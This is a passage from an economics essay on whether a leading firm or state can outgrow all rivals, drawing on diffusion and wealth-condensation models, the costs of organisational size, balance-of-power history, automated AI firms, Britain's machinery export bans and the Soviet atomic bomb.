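T grows at a constant rate λ. Φ(h) is the speed of adoption, which rises with the level of education h. So each year practice makes up a certain fraction of the distance to the frontier, and the fraction is larger where people are better educated. As long as Φ(h) is above zero, A ends up growing exactly as fast as T, and the gap settles at

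(T − A) / A = λ / Φ(h)

If the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year and Φ(h) is 4 per cent, the frontier ends up at one and a half times the level in use. If Φ(h) is 1 per cent, it ends up at three times that level. In the long run, education affects how far a country trails the frontier but not how fast the country grows.

In this model any positive amount of diffusion prevents the gap from widening forever, so Buterin's "nonzero" is literally right. But the model leaves out his first premise. T is a body of knowledge that has no owner and advances at a steady pace whatever happens, so being ahead doesn't make it grow faster.

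Nelson and Phelps did not consider a frontier that belongs to a leader with economies of scale, but the case is easy to work out. The leader gains e ln r a year on the follower, with e at 0.0143 as before, and the follower makes up Φ(r − 1). If Φ is larger than e, the follower catches up completely. If Φ is smaller, the lead still has a limit, because Φ(r − 1) eventually overtakes e ln r however small Φ is. The lead settles at about 6:1 with Φ at half a per cent, and at about 59:1 with Φ at a tenth of a per cent. At 59:1, the follower gets almost 6 percentage points of growth a year from imitation alone, although it adopts only a thousandth of what it lacks.

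So even with economies of scale, a little diffusion could cap the lead, provided that followers learn faster the further they fall behind and that e stays constant. Whether a follower at 59:1 keeps any independence depends on premise 6.

It is hard to believe that a very distant follower learns so fast. A country with few engineers can't do much with the plans for a chip factory, and making the factory more advanced doesn't help. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, compare Nelson and Phelps's version of diffusion with one that allows for this difficulty. Write A_m for the leader's level of technology and A_i for the follower's, and let g_m and g_i be the rates at which they would grow on their own. In the alternative version, which they call logistic, the follower's growth rate is

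g_i + c (1 − A_i/A_m)

In Nelson and Phelps's version the bracket would be (A_m/A_i − 1), which gives nearly the same result as the logistic form when the follower is close behind the leader. When A_m/A_i is 100, though, Nelson and Phelps's follower gains 99c a year, while the logistic follower gains 0.99c and can never gain more than c.

If c + g_i is greater than g_m, the follower's level settles at a fraction (c + g_i − g_m)/c of the leader's. For example, if the leader grows at 2 per cent on its own, the follower at 1 per cent, and c is 3 per cent, the follower ends up at two-thirds of the leader's level. If c is only half a per cent, there is still some diffusion, but too little to stop the follower's level from falling towards zero as a fraction of the leader's, because the follower can grow by at most 1.5 per cent a year.

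In this model, whether a follower falls behind for good depends on its capacity to absorb technology and to innovate, which Benhabib and Spiegel tie to schooling, and not on how far behind it starts. A country a hundred times poorer than the leader gains on it if c + g_i is high enough, while one that starts nearly level drops back permanently if that sum is too low.

They fitted both versions to the growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, measuring technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The logistic version fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of those fell further behind over the next 35 years. They estimated the threshold for 1995 at 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique,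 Nepal and Niger were still below it.

Twenty-two out of 27 is a good score, but Benhabib and Spiegel are right not to present it as a formal test, because they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth they used it to "predict". Countries where people averaged under two years of school in 1960 also tended to have other problems, any of which could have held back their growth. The better fit of the logistic version is some evidence that diffusion weakens over long distances, but weaker evidence that schooling is the deciding factor.

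The parameter c combines how much of the leader's technology reaches the follower with how much of that technology the follower can use. *Catching up and falling behind* separates the two in a later growth model. In that model, policies that promote inflows of technology speed up growth much more than subsidies for building skills do, and a country that reverses such a policy suffers a "lost decade" and is permanently poorer. This is one calibrated model, but it supports Buterin's emphasis on access.

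In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, the leader, like Nelson and Phelps's frontier, grows at a constant rate and gains nothing from being large. If we add Buterin's scale advantage, whether the follower catches up depends on the starting ratio, r. The leader now gains e ln r a year, which has no upper limit, while the follower makes up c(1 − 1/r), which can't exceed c. To gain ground from 2:1, the follower needs c to be about 2 per cent. From 10:1 it needs about 3.6 per cent, and from 100:1 about 6.6. With c at 3 per cent, a follower can catch up from 5:1 but never from 6:1.

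This seems to be the most realistic of the two-actor models, and it gives the least support for waiting to see what happens, because an amount of diffusion that would close a small gap would not stop a large one from widening.

### Luck and trade

All of these models leave out luck. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on its size, which economists call Gibrat's law. On average this is proportional growth, and no firm has an advantage, but their sizes still drift apart. Suppose two firms start at equal size and their yearly growth rates vary independently, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. After a century, there is an even chance that one is at least 2.6 times as large as the other, and after four centuries at least 6.7 times. With more firms and enough time, the luckiest firm ends up with nearly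 everything.

Economies of scale are therefore not necessary for concentration. If Gibrat's law were exactly true, premise 1 would be false, but one actor could still end up with almost everything through luck. It would take much longer, and nobody could predict which actor it would be. Preventing concentration thus requires something that counteracts luck as well as economies of scale.

Trade might. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combine random growth with exchange. The wealth W_i of agent i changes according to

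dW_i/dt = η_i W_i + Σ J_ij W_j − Σ J_ji W_i

The first term is a random return on investments, with variance 2σ². The second is what everyone else spends on agent i's products, and the third is what agent i spends on theirs. Everyone spends in proportion to their wealth, so the rich spend more than they earn from trade and the poor spend less. If all agents trade with all others at the same overall rate J, the last two terms combine to J(W̄ − W_i), where W̄ is average wealth, so trade pulls everyone's wealth towards the average.

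In the long run the proportion of agents richer than some large amount W falls off as W^(−μ), with

μ = 1 + J/σ²

If μ is below 1, a handful of agents hold a substantial part of all the wealth, however large the population. Bouchaud and Mézard call this wealth condensation. If μ is above 1, even the richest agent's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Any trade at all makes J/σ² positive, which keeps μ above 1 and prevents condensation. With σ at 10 per cent (per square root of a year, the natural unit for a random walk) and trade at 1 per cent of wealth a year, μ is 2 and fortunes take about a century to turn over.

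In a second model, any nonzero amount of diffusion is enough. This result applies less to great powers or giant firms than to individuals, because it relies on an agent's share shrinking as the population grows, which gives little protection when there are only five agents. If J is small, μ is barely above 1 and wealth is still very unequal. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) restates both points, that when everyone trades with everyone, no small group of agents takes over, but the distribution of wealth remains broad.

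The assumption that everyone trades with everyone is crucial. Bouchaud and Mézard also simulated a random network in which each agent has four trading partners on average. There, J/σ² has to be above roughly 0.3 to prevent condensation, so trade has a real threshold again. If the agents stand in a line or on a flat grid and trade only with those nearby, wealth in a large population eventually condenses at any rate of trade.

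The likely reason is that wealth doesn't spread far enough. A trader on a line who gets a windfall enriches her two neighbours, who spend much of the money with her. It takes a very long time for any of it to reach the other end of the line, and by then somebody has had another windfall. Bouchaud and Mézard therefore recommend exchange with distant partners in particular.

Later studies agree that networks matter. *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) uses a less extreme definition of condensation, in which the variance of wealth becomes infinite. This happens when J is at or below σ² if all agents trade with one another, but the threshold is higher on a random network. *Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies* adds a case with fixed total wealth, where a single agent comes to hold a finite share of the total at a critical level of average wealth.

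If technology spreads as wealth does in these models, the number of actors the leader's technology reaches matters, as well as how much of it gets out. Leaders that share generously with two close allies may do little for anyone else. The analogy is imperfect, since a rich agent gives up the money she spends, whereas an actor that shares a technique can go on using it. Trade in Bouchaud and Mézard's model both lifts the follower and holds back the leader, but sharing knowledge only lifts the follower.

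In their model, an income tax reduces inequality, and does so even more if the state returns part of the revenue to everyone in equal amounts. A flat wealth tax whose revenue disappears doesn't change the ratios between fortunes. Combined with a redistributed income tax, it makes inequality slightly worse, because it slows the growth of incomes and so reduces the payments to poorer agents that narrow the distribution.

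### Better odds for the rich

In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, agents become rich only through luck. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2018) adds an advantage for rich agents, which makes its model the closest of the four to Buterin's argument.

The starting point is the yard-sale model. Two agents meet at random and toss a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner a fixed fraction of whatever the poorer of the two owns. Although the odds are even, one agent ends up with everything. If the stake is 20 per cent and the poorer agent has 100 units, one win and one loss, in either order, leave her with 96, as long as she remains the poorer. The richer agent risks a smaller fraction of what he has, so he can survive a longer run of losses.

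Boghosian and colleagues add a tax on wealth, which the state divides equally among all agents, and a bias in the coin. In a short time Δt, the wealth w of an agent who meets a partner with wealth x changes by

Δw = τ (W/N − w) Δt + √(γΔt) min(w, x) η

The first term is redistribution, where τ is the tax rate and W/N is average wealth. The second is the coin toss, where η is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and γ measures how much agents trade. The bias makes the average value of η proportional to ζ(w − x), so the richer agent tends to win, and wins more often the greater the difference in wealth. ζ is the strength of this bias, called wealth-attained advantage.

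The outcome depends on which of ζ and τ is larger. If ζ is at or below τ, no single agent holds a noticeable share of the total. If ζ is above τ, one agent, the oligarch, ends up with the share

1 − τ/ζ

and everyone else divides the rest. With ζ ten per cent above τ the oligarch has 9 per cent of all wealth, with ζ at twice τ it has half, and with ζ at ten times τ it has 90 per cent. Boghosian and colleagues found the formula by solving their equations numerically (it holds to eight significant digits), and simulations with 64 to 512 agents come close to it.

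A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows where the formula comes from. If S is the oligarch's share of all wealth, the tax takes a fraction τ of the oligarch's wealth each year, however large S is. Its winnings come from other people's wealth, so they shrink as S grows, adding a fraction ζ(1 − S) each year. The two balance when 1 − S equals τ/ζ.

This is the same kind of threshold as e against d, with advantage on one side and something that spreads resources on the other. But in the two-actor equation, the lead of an actor just past the threshold grows without limit, while here the leader stops at a small share. The difference comes partly from the tax and partly from the exact form of the bias. In an earlier version by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer agent has the same edge in every toss, however small the difference in wealth, and the economy jumps straight from no oligarch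 to one who owns everything.

Boghosian and colleagues suggest that most countries have already passed the threshold. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everybody has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For wealth, it is between 0.6 and 0.8 in the great majority of countries, and at or below 0.25 in most hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have measured. In the model, a value above 0.6 indicates an oligarch unless redistribution is very low. Their conclusion is a large one to draw from a model in which nobody produces or consumes anything, and they admit that τ is hard to relate to real data. Thousands of large fortunes can also produce a high Gini coefficient without any one of them dominating.

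If τ stands in for openness, the formula implies that any value above zero is enough to keep the oligarch from having, in Buterin's word, *everything*. The others' share can still be very small, though. If ζ is a hundred times τ, they have one per cent between them.

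## The costs of size and the coalitions that form against a leader

In the models of diffusion, followers keep pace only if knowledge or wealth continues to reach them from the leader. But a leader could also stall without any diffusion, because large organisations are hard to run (which would make premise 3 of Buterin's argument false) and because they make enemies.

### Why size has a price

A weaver who needs yarn can buy it from a spinner each morning or put a spinner on the payroll. Buying takes time because she has to find a seller and agree on a price, whereas an employee only needs an instruction. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why, in that case, one enormous firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that giving instructions also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows. Managers have more to arrange and arrange it less well, so more workers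 and machines end up in the wrong place. As the business school IMD summarises it, a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market.

Oliver Williamson's "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967) explains one reason the cost rises with size. A boss can supervise only a few people directly, so a bigger firm needs more layers of managers, and each layer passes on a little less of what the boss intended. Managers lose some of the intent when they summarize it and change some of it to suit their own interests.

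Suppose every manager directs ten people and each layer preserves 90 per cent of the intent. A worker who did exactly what the boss wanted would produce 1 unit a year, and each worker costs 0.6 units, including a share of the managers' pay. (These numbers are only an illustration, and Williamson's own model also lets pay rise with rank.)

| Workers | Layers | Intent that arrives | Profit per worker | Total profit |
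|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 0.30 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 81% | 0.21 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% | 0.13 | 129 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 66% | 0.06 | 561 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 59% | −0.01 | −951 |

The firm makes the most profit with 10,000 workers and loses money with 100,000. If it reinvests its profits, its growth rate depends on its profit per worker, which falls with each tenfold increase in size. The fall corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.85 between 10 and 100 workers and 0.64 between 1,000 and 10,000. This disadvantage gets worse as an actor grows, while the advantage of spreading a fixed cost fades.

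Real firms evidently cope better than the one in the table. Walmart employs about two million people and makes a profit, so it must lose less than 10 per cent per layer or have a way round the problem. Williamson later studied one such way, which is to split the firm into divisions and judge each by its profits, so that head office needn't follow what happens inside them. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that loss of control need not limit a firm's size, and that its effect depends largely on how supervision works. Williamson's model makes a limit plausible but doesn't establish where it is.

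Another problem for states is that their citizens want different things. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weigh this against the savings from sharing one government. They imagine people living along a line, with each country's government in the middle of its stretch of the line. The further people live from their government, the less its policies suit them.

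Suppose a country has 10 million people, each person pays 10 units for the fixed costs of government, and unsuitable policies cost the average person another 10. If the country doubles in size, the first cost falls to 5, but the average distance doubles and the second rises to 20. The total goes from 20 to 25. Halving the country would also raise it to 25, so 10 million is the best size.

Free trade reduces the advantage of being a large country, because a country that can sell to the whole world doesn't need a large market at home. Alesina and Spolaore think this helps explain why the number of independent countries has risen from about 75 just after the Second World War to more than 190.

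Their model also predicts that rulers who don't need their subjects' consent will build countries that are too large, because the rulers collect the taxes while their subjects put up with the policies. Differing preferences therefore limit a state's size mainly when unhappy regions can vote or leave. If Buterin is right that coercion is becoming more likely, this limit weakens as the need for it grows.

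### What firms' growth reveals about the exponent

Firms offer the best data for estimating the growth exponent, because there are millions of them and they report their size every year. Two 1987 studies of US manufacturing found that smaller firms grew faster on average. David Evans studied firms from 100 industries in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and found that the difference shrank among larger firms. Bronwyn Hall studied about 1,800 listed companies, which employed most of the sector's workers, between 1972 and 1983. She tested Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's expected growth rate doesn't depend on its size, and could reject it only weakly for her smaller firms and not at all for her larger ones.

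So p is somewhat below 1 for small firms and close to 1 for large ones. If a firm grows at 6 per cent a year and one ten times its size grows at 4 per cent, p is about 0.82.

Small firms that do badly tend to close and drop out of the data, which can make small firms look better than they are. Evans and Hall both checked for this, and it didn't account for their results. Age is a more serious complication, because small firms are often young, and young firms that survive grow quickly. In "Who Creates Jobs?" (2013), John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda used census data on nearly all private US employers and found no systematic relationship between size and growth once they compared firms of the same age. That would put p near 1 for small firms too.

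The distribution of firm sizes supports the same conclusion. Robert Axtell's "Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes" (2001) uses 1997 census data on about 5.5 million firms to show that the number of firms with at least s employees is proportional to s^(−1.06) over almost the whole range. So for every hundred firms with at least 1,000 employees, about nine have at least 10,000. Random proportional growth produces a distribution like this if something, such as the arrival of new firms, keeps small firms from dwindling away. If p were well below 1, very large firms would be much rarer, and if it were well above 1 for long enough, one firm would be far larger than the rest. Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, has about 1 per cent of the country's workers. Other processes can produce the same distribution, so it supports the conclusion but does not measure p.

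A leader has to survive long enough to use its advantage. In "The Mortality of Companies" (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. About half of the companies trading at any time had disappeared ten and a half years later, and old companies were as likely to disappear as young ones. At that rate, a typical listed company has about a 4 per cent chance of lasting the 49 years that Buterin's leader would need to go from 2:1 to 4:1 at a constant scale advantage.

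This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, and many companies stop because another company buys them. Their factories and patents then belong to the buyer, often a bigger firm, so these deaths can speed up concentration. The study also isn't direct evidence about p, since it concerns age, and a constant death rate is compatible with any growth exponent among the survivors.

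The strongest evidence on Buterin's side comes from "100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration" (2024), a study of a century of tax statistics by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann. The largest 1 per cent of US corporations held about 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by the late 2010s. The share of the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Those industries also increased their output faster, which is hard to explain if the big firms were merely overcharging their customers. Kwon and colleagues conclude that economies of scale have been getting stronger.

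This need not contradict the other studies. For the top 0.1 per cent's share to rise from 47 to 88 per cent in just under ninety years, the group's assets must have grown about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Some of that growth can come from changes in the group's membership. A firm that triples in size and joins the group raises its share, even if the firms already there grew no faster than average. Luck alone also concentrates assets in this way, as Gibrat's law implies, and so would weaker diffusion of knowledge between firms. The top 0.1 per cent still contains thousands of corporations, and a rising share for that many firms is compatible with p slightly above 1, or with p equal to 1 and the effects of luck over a century.

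These studies don't give the exponent that Buterin needs, because they all measure how firms grew after rivals had copied them, employees had left and competition authorities had intervened. A measured p of 1 could mean that size brings no advantage in growth, or that it brings a substantial advantage which diffusion has cancelled, as Buterin believes. The data do show that something has kept large firms' growth close to proportional, and that neither the advantages of size nor its disadvantages have outweighed the other by much.

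### When followers combine

A leader that runs itself perfectly can still lose to an alliance. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this the centre of his theory of international politics. He argued that states want above all to survive and no authority protects them from each other, so they work against whichever state threatens to dominate. They can form alliances (external balancing) or build up their own strength (internal balancing), which includes copying the leader's weapons and institutions. Copying is a form of diffusion, so only alliances and a state's own efforts count as a separate check on the leader. Waltz concluded that "hegemony leads to balance" and thought this had held in every century on record.

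In modern Europe, coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their earlier finding that Europe's great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, though not against weaker leaders.

But Waltz's followers had built the theory on European history and mostly tested it against the same history. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains eight case studies from outside Europe or from much earlier periods, including Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

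The result depends on what counts as balancing, so the researchers define it strictly. A state balances only if it acts to check the power that might dominate the whole system. Joining that power to defeat a local rival is the opposite of balancing. Where one state did come to dominate, the researchers also asked whether others had tried to balance and failed, because the theory might be right about how states behave and wrong only about the outcome.

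Again and again, one state came to dominate the others. "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (2007), by Wohlforth and eight co-authors, examines the same cases over more than two thousand years and concludes that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. An alliance also protects states that stay out of it, so each state would rather leave the fighting to others. States may not know in time who the real threat is, and a coalition against the old leader can clear the way for the next one. A clever leader also pays some of its opponents to stand aside. The Chinese state of Qin worked to encourage such divisions. Its six main rivals formed alliances against it many times, but Qin made separate deals with some of them and bribed ministers in others, and by 221 BCE it had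 conquered all six.

Whenever p is above 1, followers lose ground to the leader by waiting to form a coalition. In the earlier example with p at 1.28, the leader starts with 200 units and each follower with 100. Three followers together begin with one and a half times the leader's resources, but if they grow separately, the leader has more than all three combined by year 25. Five followers begin with two and a half times the leader's resources and fall behind by year 38, so two more allies delay the crossover by only thirteen years. If followers wait until the danger is unmistakable, even a coalition of all of them may be too small.

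These cases fall short as evidence for a singleton. Defenders of balance-of-power theory could point out that none of the dominant states controlled everything. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies even though the Parthian Empire lay on its eastern border. Assyria lasted only until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it at the end of the seventh century BCE.

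The historical cases give less reason to expect that balance will return. Expanding empires kept meeting new opponents at their edges, some of whom had formed states in response to the pressure. European states could call on Russia and the United States for help. If one state dominated the whole planet, there would be no outside powers left to oppose it.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of European alliances and found that great powers seldom combined against the leading sea power. This exception suits Buterin's argument better than the rule does. When power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, while alliances with it became larger and more frequent. Levy and Thompson suggest that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory.

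A firm or state that pulls ahead through technology probably looks more like Britain in 1850 than Napoleon's France. It offers its neighbours products and investment before it threatens them, if it ever does, and each neighbour gains by staying on good terms. Rival firms also face a legal obstacle to forming a coalition, since competition law often forbids them to act together.

Some political scientists still expect states to balance against a leading power. Walt (2026) argues in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. That reaction may not amount to balancing, however. In the 2000s, scholars used the term "soft balancing" for milder resistance to the United States, and critics replied that it described ordinary diplomatic friction. A state can complain about the leader, and even raise tariffs against it, without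 reducing the leader's advantage.

In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Daniel Nexon reviews four books on the subject. He thinks the strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, but that a weak version might be consistent with it, as long as it doesn't derive a balanced outcome from the pressures on individual states. That seems right, so a follower may find allies but can't count on them.

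### What automation would change

Buterin claims in his December essay that automation is removing the costs of size. The history of empires gives this some support. Kaufman and colleagues observe that empires grew larger and more stable when their rulers found better ways to administer them, and that a new technique could quickly transform an international system. The link between information technology and corporate concentration in Kwon and colleagues' data also fits Buterin's claim, though it doesn't prove that computers made big firms easier to manage.

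The best case for Buterin's claim is an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with the economist Ege Erdil and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines AI systems that can do practically any job a human can. A firm of such systems would have advantages unrelated to their intelligence. It could make as many copies of its best engineer as it could afford the computing power to run, and each copy would have judgement that no manual contains. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

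Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers and the reports they send up. In Patel's scenario, copies of an AI Sundar replace them all, reviewing every piece of code and conducting every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn. The copies share its goals, so none of them pursues a private agenda, and they can exchange internal representations directly, so almost no information is lost.

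In Williamson's model, this means that each layer preserves nearly all of the intent. If the loss per layer in the earlier example falls from 10 per cent to 5, the most profitable size rises from 10,000 workers to a billion. If the loss stays at 10 per cent but each manager directs a hundred workers instead of ten, the most profitable size is 100 million. Modest improvements in coordination could therefore remove any practical limit on size long before anyone built a perfect mega-Sundar.

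Patel also addresses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't multiply until they have driven out all the others. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people or the culture they share. An automated firm could copy both. It would also escape the ageing that makes successful companies sluggish, so the mortality figures for today's companies might be a poor guide to how long it would last.

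Patel gives himself only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and he doesn't conclude that one firm must take over the economy. A firm can plan internally only if something outside it shows whether its plans are any good, and for today's firms that is profit and loss. A firm that bought and sold only within itself would lose that check, and could get better at carrying out bad plans. When 30,000 human managers disagree with the chief executive, some of them are right, but managers who are copies of each other share the same blind spots, which makes the danger worse.

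Cheaper coordination would also help small firms. Coase noted in 1937 that an invention like the telephone lowers both the cost of running a firm and the cost of dealing with outsiders, so firms grow only if the first cost falls by more. Cal Newport's *Naval Ravikant, Email, and the Future of Work* reports that the investor Naval Ravikant applies the same reasoning to the internet. If finding and hiring the right contractor gets easier, firms have less reason to employ people and should shrink. An AI agent that can negotiate and check a contract in seconds would also favor smaller firms. Patel expects the savings inside the firm to be larger, because an exact copy makes an ideal colleague, while rival firms' systems still have reasons to mislead each other. He may be right, but he is guessing about relative costs, because nobody has experience with fully automated firms yet.

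Removing the costs of size is not enough to make growth superlinear. If no intent gets lost at any layer, profit per worker in Williamson's model is the same at every size, so the growth exponent rises to 1 but no higher. To push it above 1, size must also bring a lasting advantage. Patel offers two candidates. First, a large firm can spread the fixed cost of training its AI over more copies, but this advantage fades with size unless training costs grow along with the firms. Second, millions of copies that share everything they learn will have more ideas. This advantage might not fade, but only if doubling the number of copies keeps more than doubling the firm's progress.

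Automation does less to solve the problems of size that come from what other people want. A state that could easily administer a continent would still govern people who disagree about language, religion and taxes. AI might let it tailor policies to each town, which would reduce Alesina and Spolaore's cost of distance, or it might help the state suppress towns that disagree. Either would make a large state easier to rule, but only suppression would let the ruler ignore what people want. The fear that leads other states to form alliances would remain, and they would have more reason to fear a leader that no longer suffered from bad management.

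Patel expects the problem of control inside the firm to become more severe at the top, between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing. Copying a manager also copies any difference between its goals and the owners'.

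## Whether diffusion has held leaders back in the past

If followers can't rely on bad management or hostile alliances to stop a leader, they depend mainly on diffusion. Premise 4 of Buterin's argument is that too little diffusion reaches them. He thinks enough reached them in the past, but that this is now changing. The claim about the past can be tested against history, and the hardest cases for it are leaders that tried to keep their technology to themselves.

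### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy (1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or luring skilled workers abroad. By the end of the eighteenth century, anyone who recruited an artisan for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and the artisan could lose his nationality and property.

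The water frame, Richard Arkwright's water-powered machine for spinning cotton, still spread abroad. English mills first used it in 1769, and it had reached France by 1779 and the Netherlands by 1785, as Duncan Weldon notes in Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*. At least 1,000 British artisans moved to France between 1710 and 1800. According to a US history textbook from Macmillan, thousands of mechanics also sailed to America disguised as labourers.

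The most important of them was Samuel Slater, an overseer in an English mill that used Arkwright's machines. Jeremy writes that Slater decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid another man a premium for textile machinery. According to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*, he passed as a farmer and carried the details of the water frame in his memory. In December 1790 he started the first permanent cotton-spinning mill in the United States, at Pawtucket, Rhode Island. Mechanics he had trained helped build others, and by about 1810 the country had 61 mills with more than 31,000 spindles.

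Machines were much less useful without people who understood them. In 1783 a spinning mule arrived in Philadelphia, but a man who had already built simpler spinning machines there failed to assemble it. In the 1820s, parliamentary committees asked whether the French could copy textile machinery from drawings. London's engineers thought they could, but manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow, who knew the machines better, thought that even a model would not be enough and that a copyist would need a full-size machine.

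Skill could take a generation to spread. The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud toured a large Welsh ironworks in 1817, when French ironmaking was perhaps 35 years behind British ironmaking. Over the following years he brought in about fifty British workers. They were expensive, but Dufaud told an official inquiry in 1829 that his French workers still burned more fuel and wasted more iron. The French workers had started in their twenties, and he expected their children to be as good as the English.

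Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to study Britain's attempts to keep artisans and machines from leaving the country, and found that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. According to the parliamentary debates in Hansard, a select committee recommended repealing the laws against artisans going abroad in May 1824, and Parliament did so within weeks. Mechanics could then leave freely, but they still could not take machines abroad unless the Board of Trade granted a license. The Board received 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843 and refused only about a tenth.

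When William Gladstone moved the ban's repeal in August 1843, he said, according to Hansard, that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50 per cent more than British ones for machinery because they had to have it smuggled. He said the premium fell to 20 or 30 per cent after Belgium began making its own. Some of the ban's supporters estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it produced, so even the higher premium would have added only about 2.5 per cent to the cost of foreign cloth. Gladstone wanted repeal and had reason to pick modest figures, but they fit what Weldon describes as the consensus among economic historians, that the bans made copying more expensive and delayed it but didn't prevent it.

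The ban also helped to create competitors. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in the boom year of 1838. A speaker in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* complained that Britain's best machine-makers were emigrating daily to build abroad what they could not export. Relaxing the ban had the opposite effect. Gladstone cited a petition in which British machine-makers claimed that Zurich had given up making cotton machinery once Lancashire could sell there. The petitioners had an interest in saying so, but Belgian machine-makers made the same complaint. Free sale spread the use of the machines but left fewer places able to build them, which is close to what Buterin dislikes about closed products today.

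### Britain's rise and fall

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced just under 3 per cent of world output in 1700, 9 per cent in 1870, 8 per cent in 1913 and just under 3 per cent again in 2008. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the rise during the industrial revolution at eightfold, but in Maddison's figures the rise is that large only when measured from 1500. Britain's share of manufacturing peaked much higher. According to Paul Bairoch, also an economic historian, it was about 2 per cent of the world total in 1750, 23 per cent in 1880 and 14 per cent in 1913, by which time the United States made 32 per cent.

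Britain, with a fiftieth of the world's people, came to make almost a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, then lost its lead without losing a war to the countries that overtook it. This is what we would expect if diffusion were stronger than the advantage of size, but it doesn't show that diffusion was the only cause. The United States also had more land and a fast-growing population, and by 1900 German firms led the world in synthetic dyes, where they had little left to copy.

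Followers also needed a reason to adopt what they could copy. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) uses the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment. Between 1803 and 1815, the fighting shielded some regions of the French Empire from British trade much better than others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects in cotton. The better-shielded regions added more mechanised spinning capacity, and in the long run they had more of the industry and more productive firms. Mills across the Empire presumably had access to much the same knowledge, but those in better-shielded regions were more able to survive British competition while they learned to use that knowledge.

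### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American lead had looked decisive, and the United States had guarded it closely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the project from Washington, had predicted three or four. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

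Espionage explains part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A younger physicist, Theodore Hall, independently gave them another, so Soviet scientists could check one against the other. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet project, insisted on copying the American design for the first test, even though his physicists were working on a better one.

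Espionage doesn't fully explain how quickly the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without intelligence it would have had one by 1951 or 1952. The spies saved the designers time, but the slowest part of the work was finding uranium and turning it into plutonium, which took mines, reactors and a vast amount of forced labour. The Soviet Union also learned from what the United States had made public. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most useful secret, that a bomb could be built. Later that month, in August 1945, the American government openly published the Smyth Report, a general account of how its scientists had built the bomb, and a Soviet publisher soon printed a translation.

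Perfect secrecy at Los Alamos might therefore have extended the American nuclear monopoly from four years to six or seven. It is impossible to know whether the United States could have used those years to impose its will on everyone else, but it made no serious attempt to do so in the four years it had.

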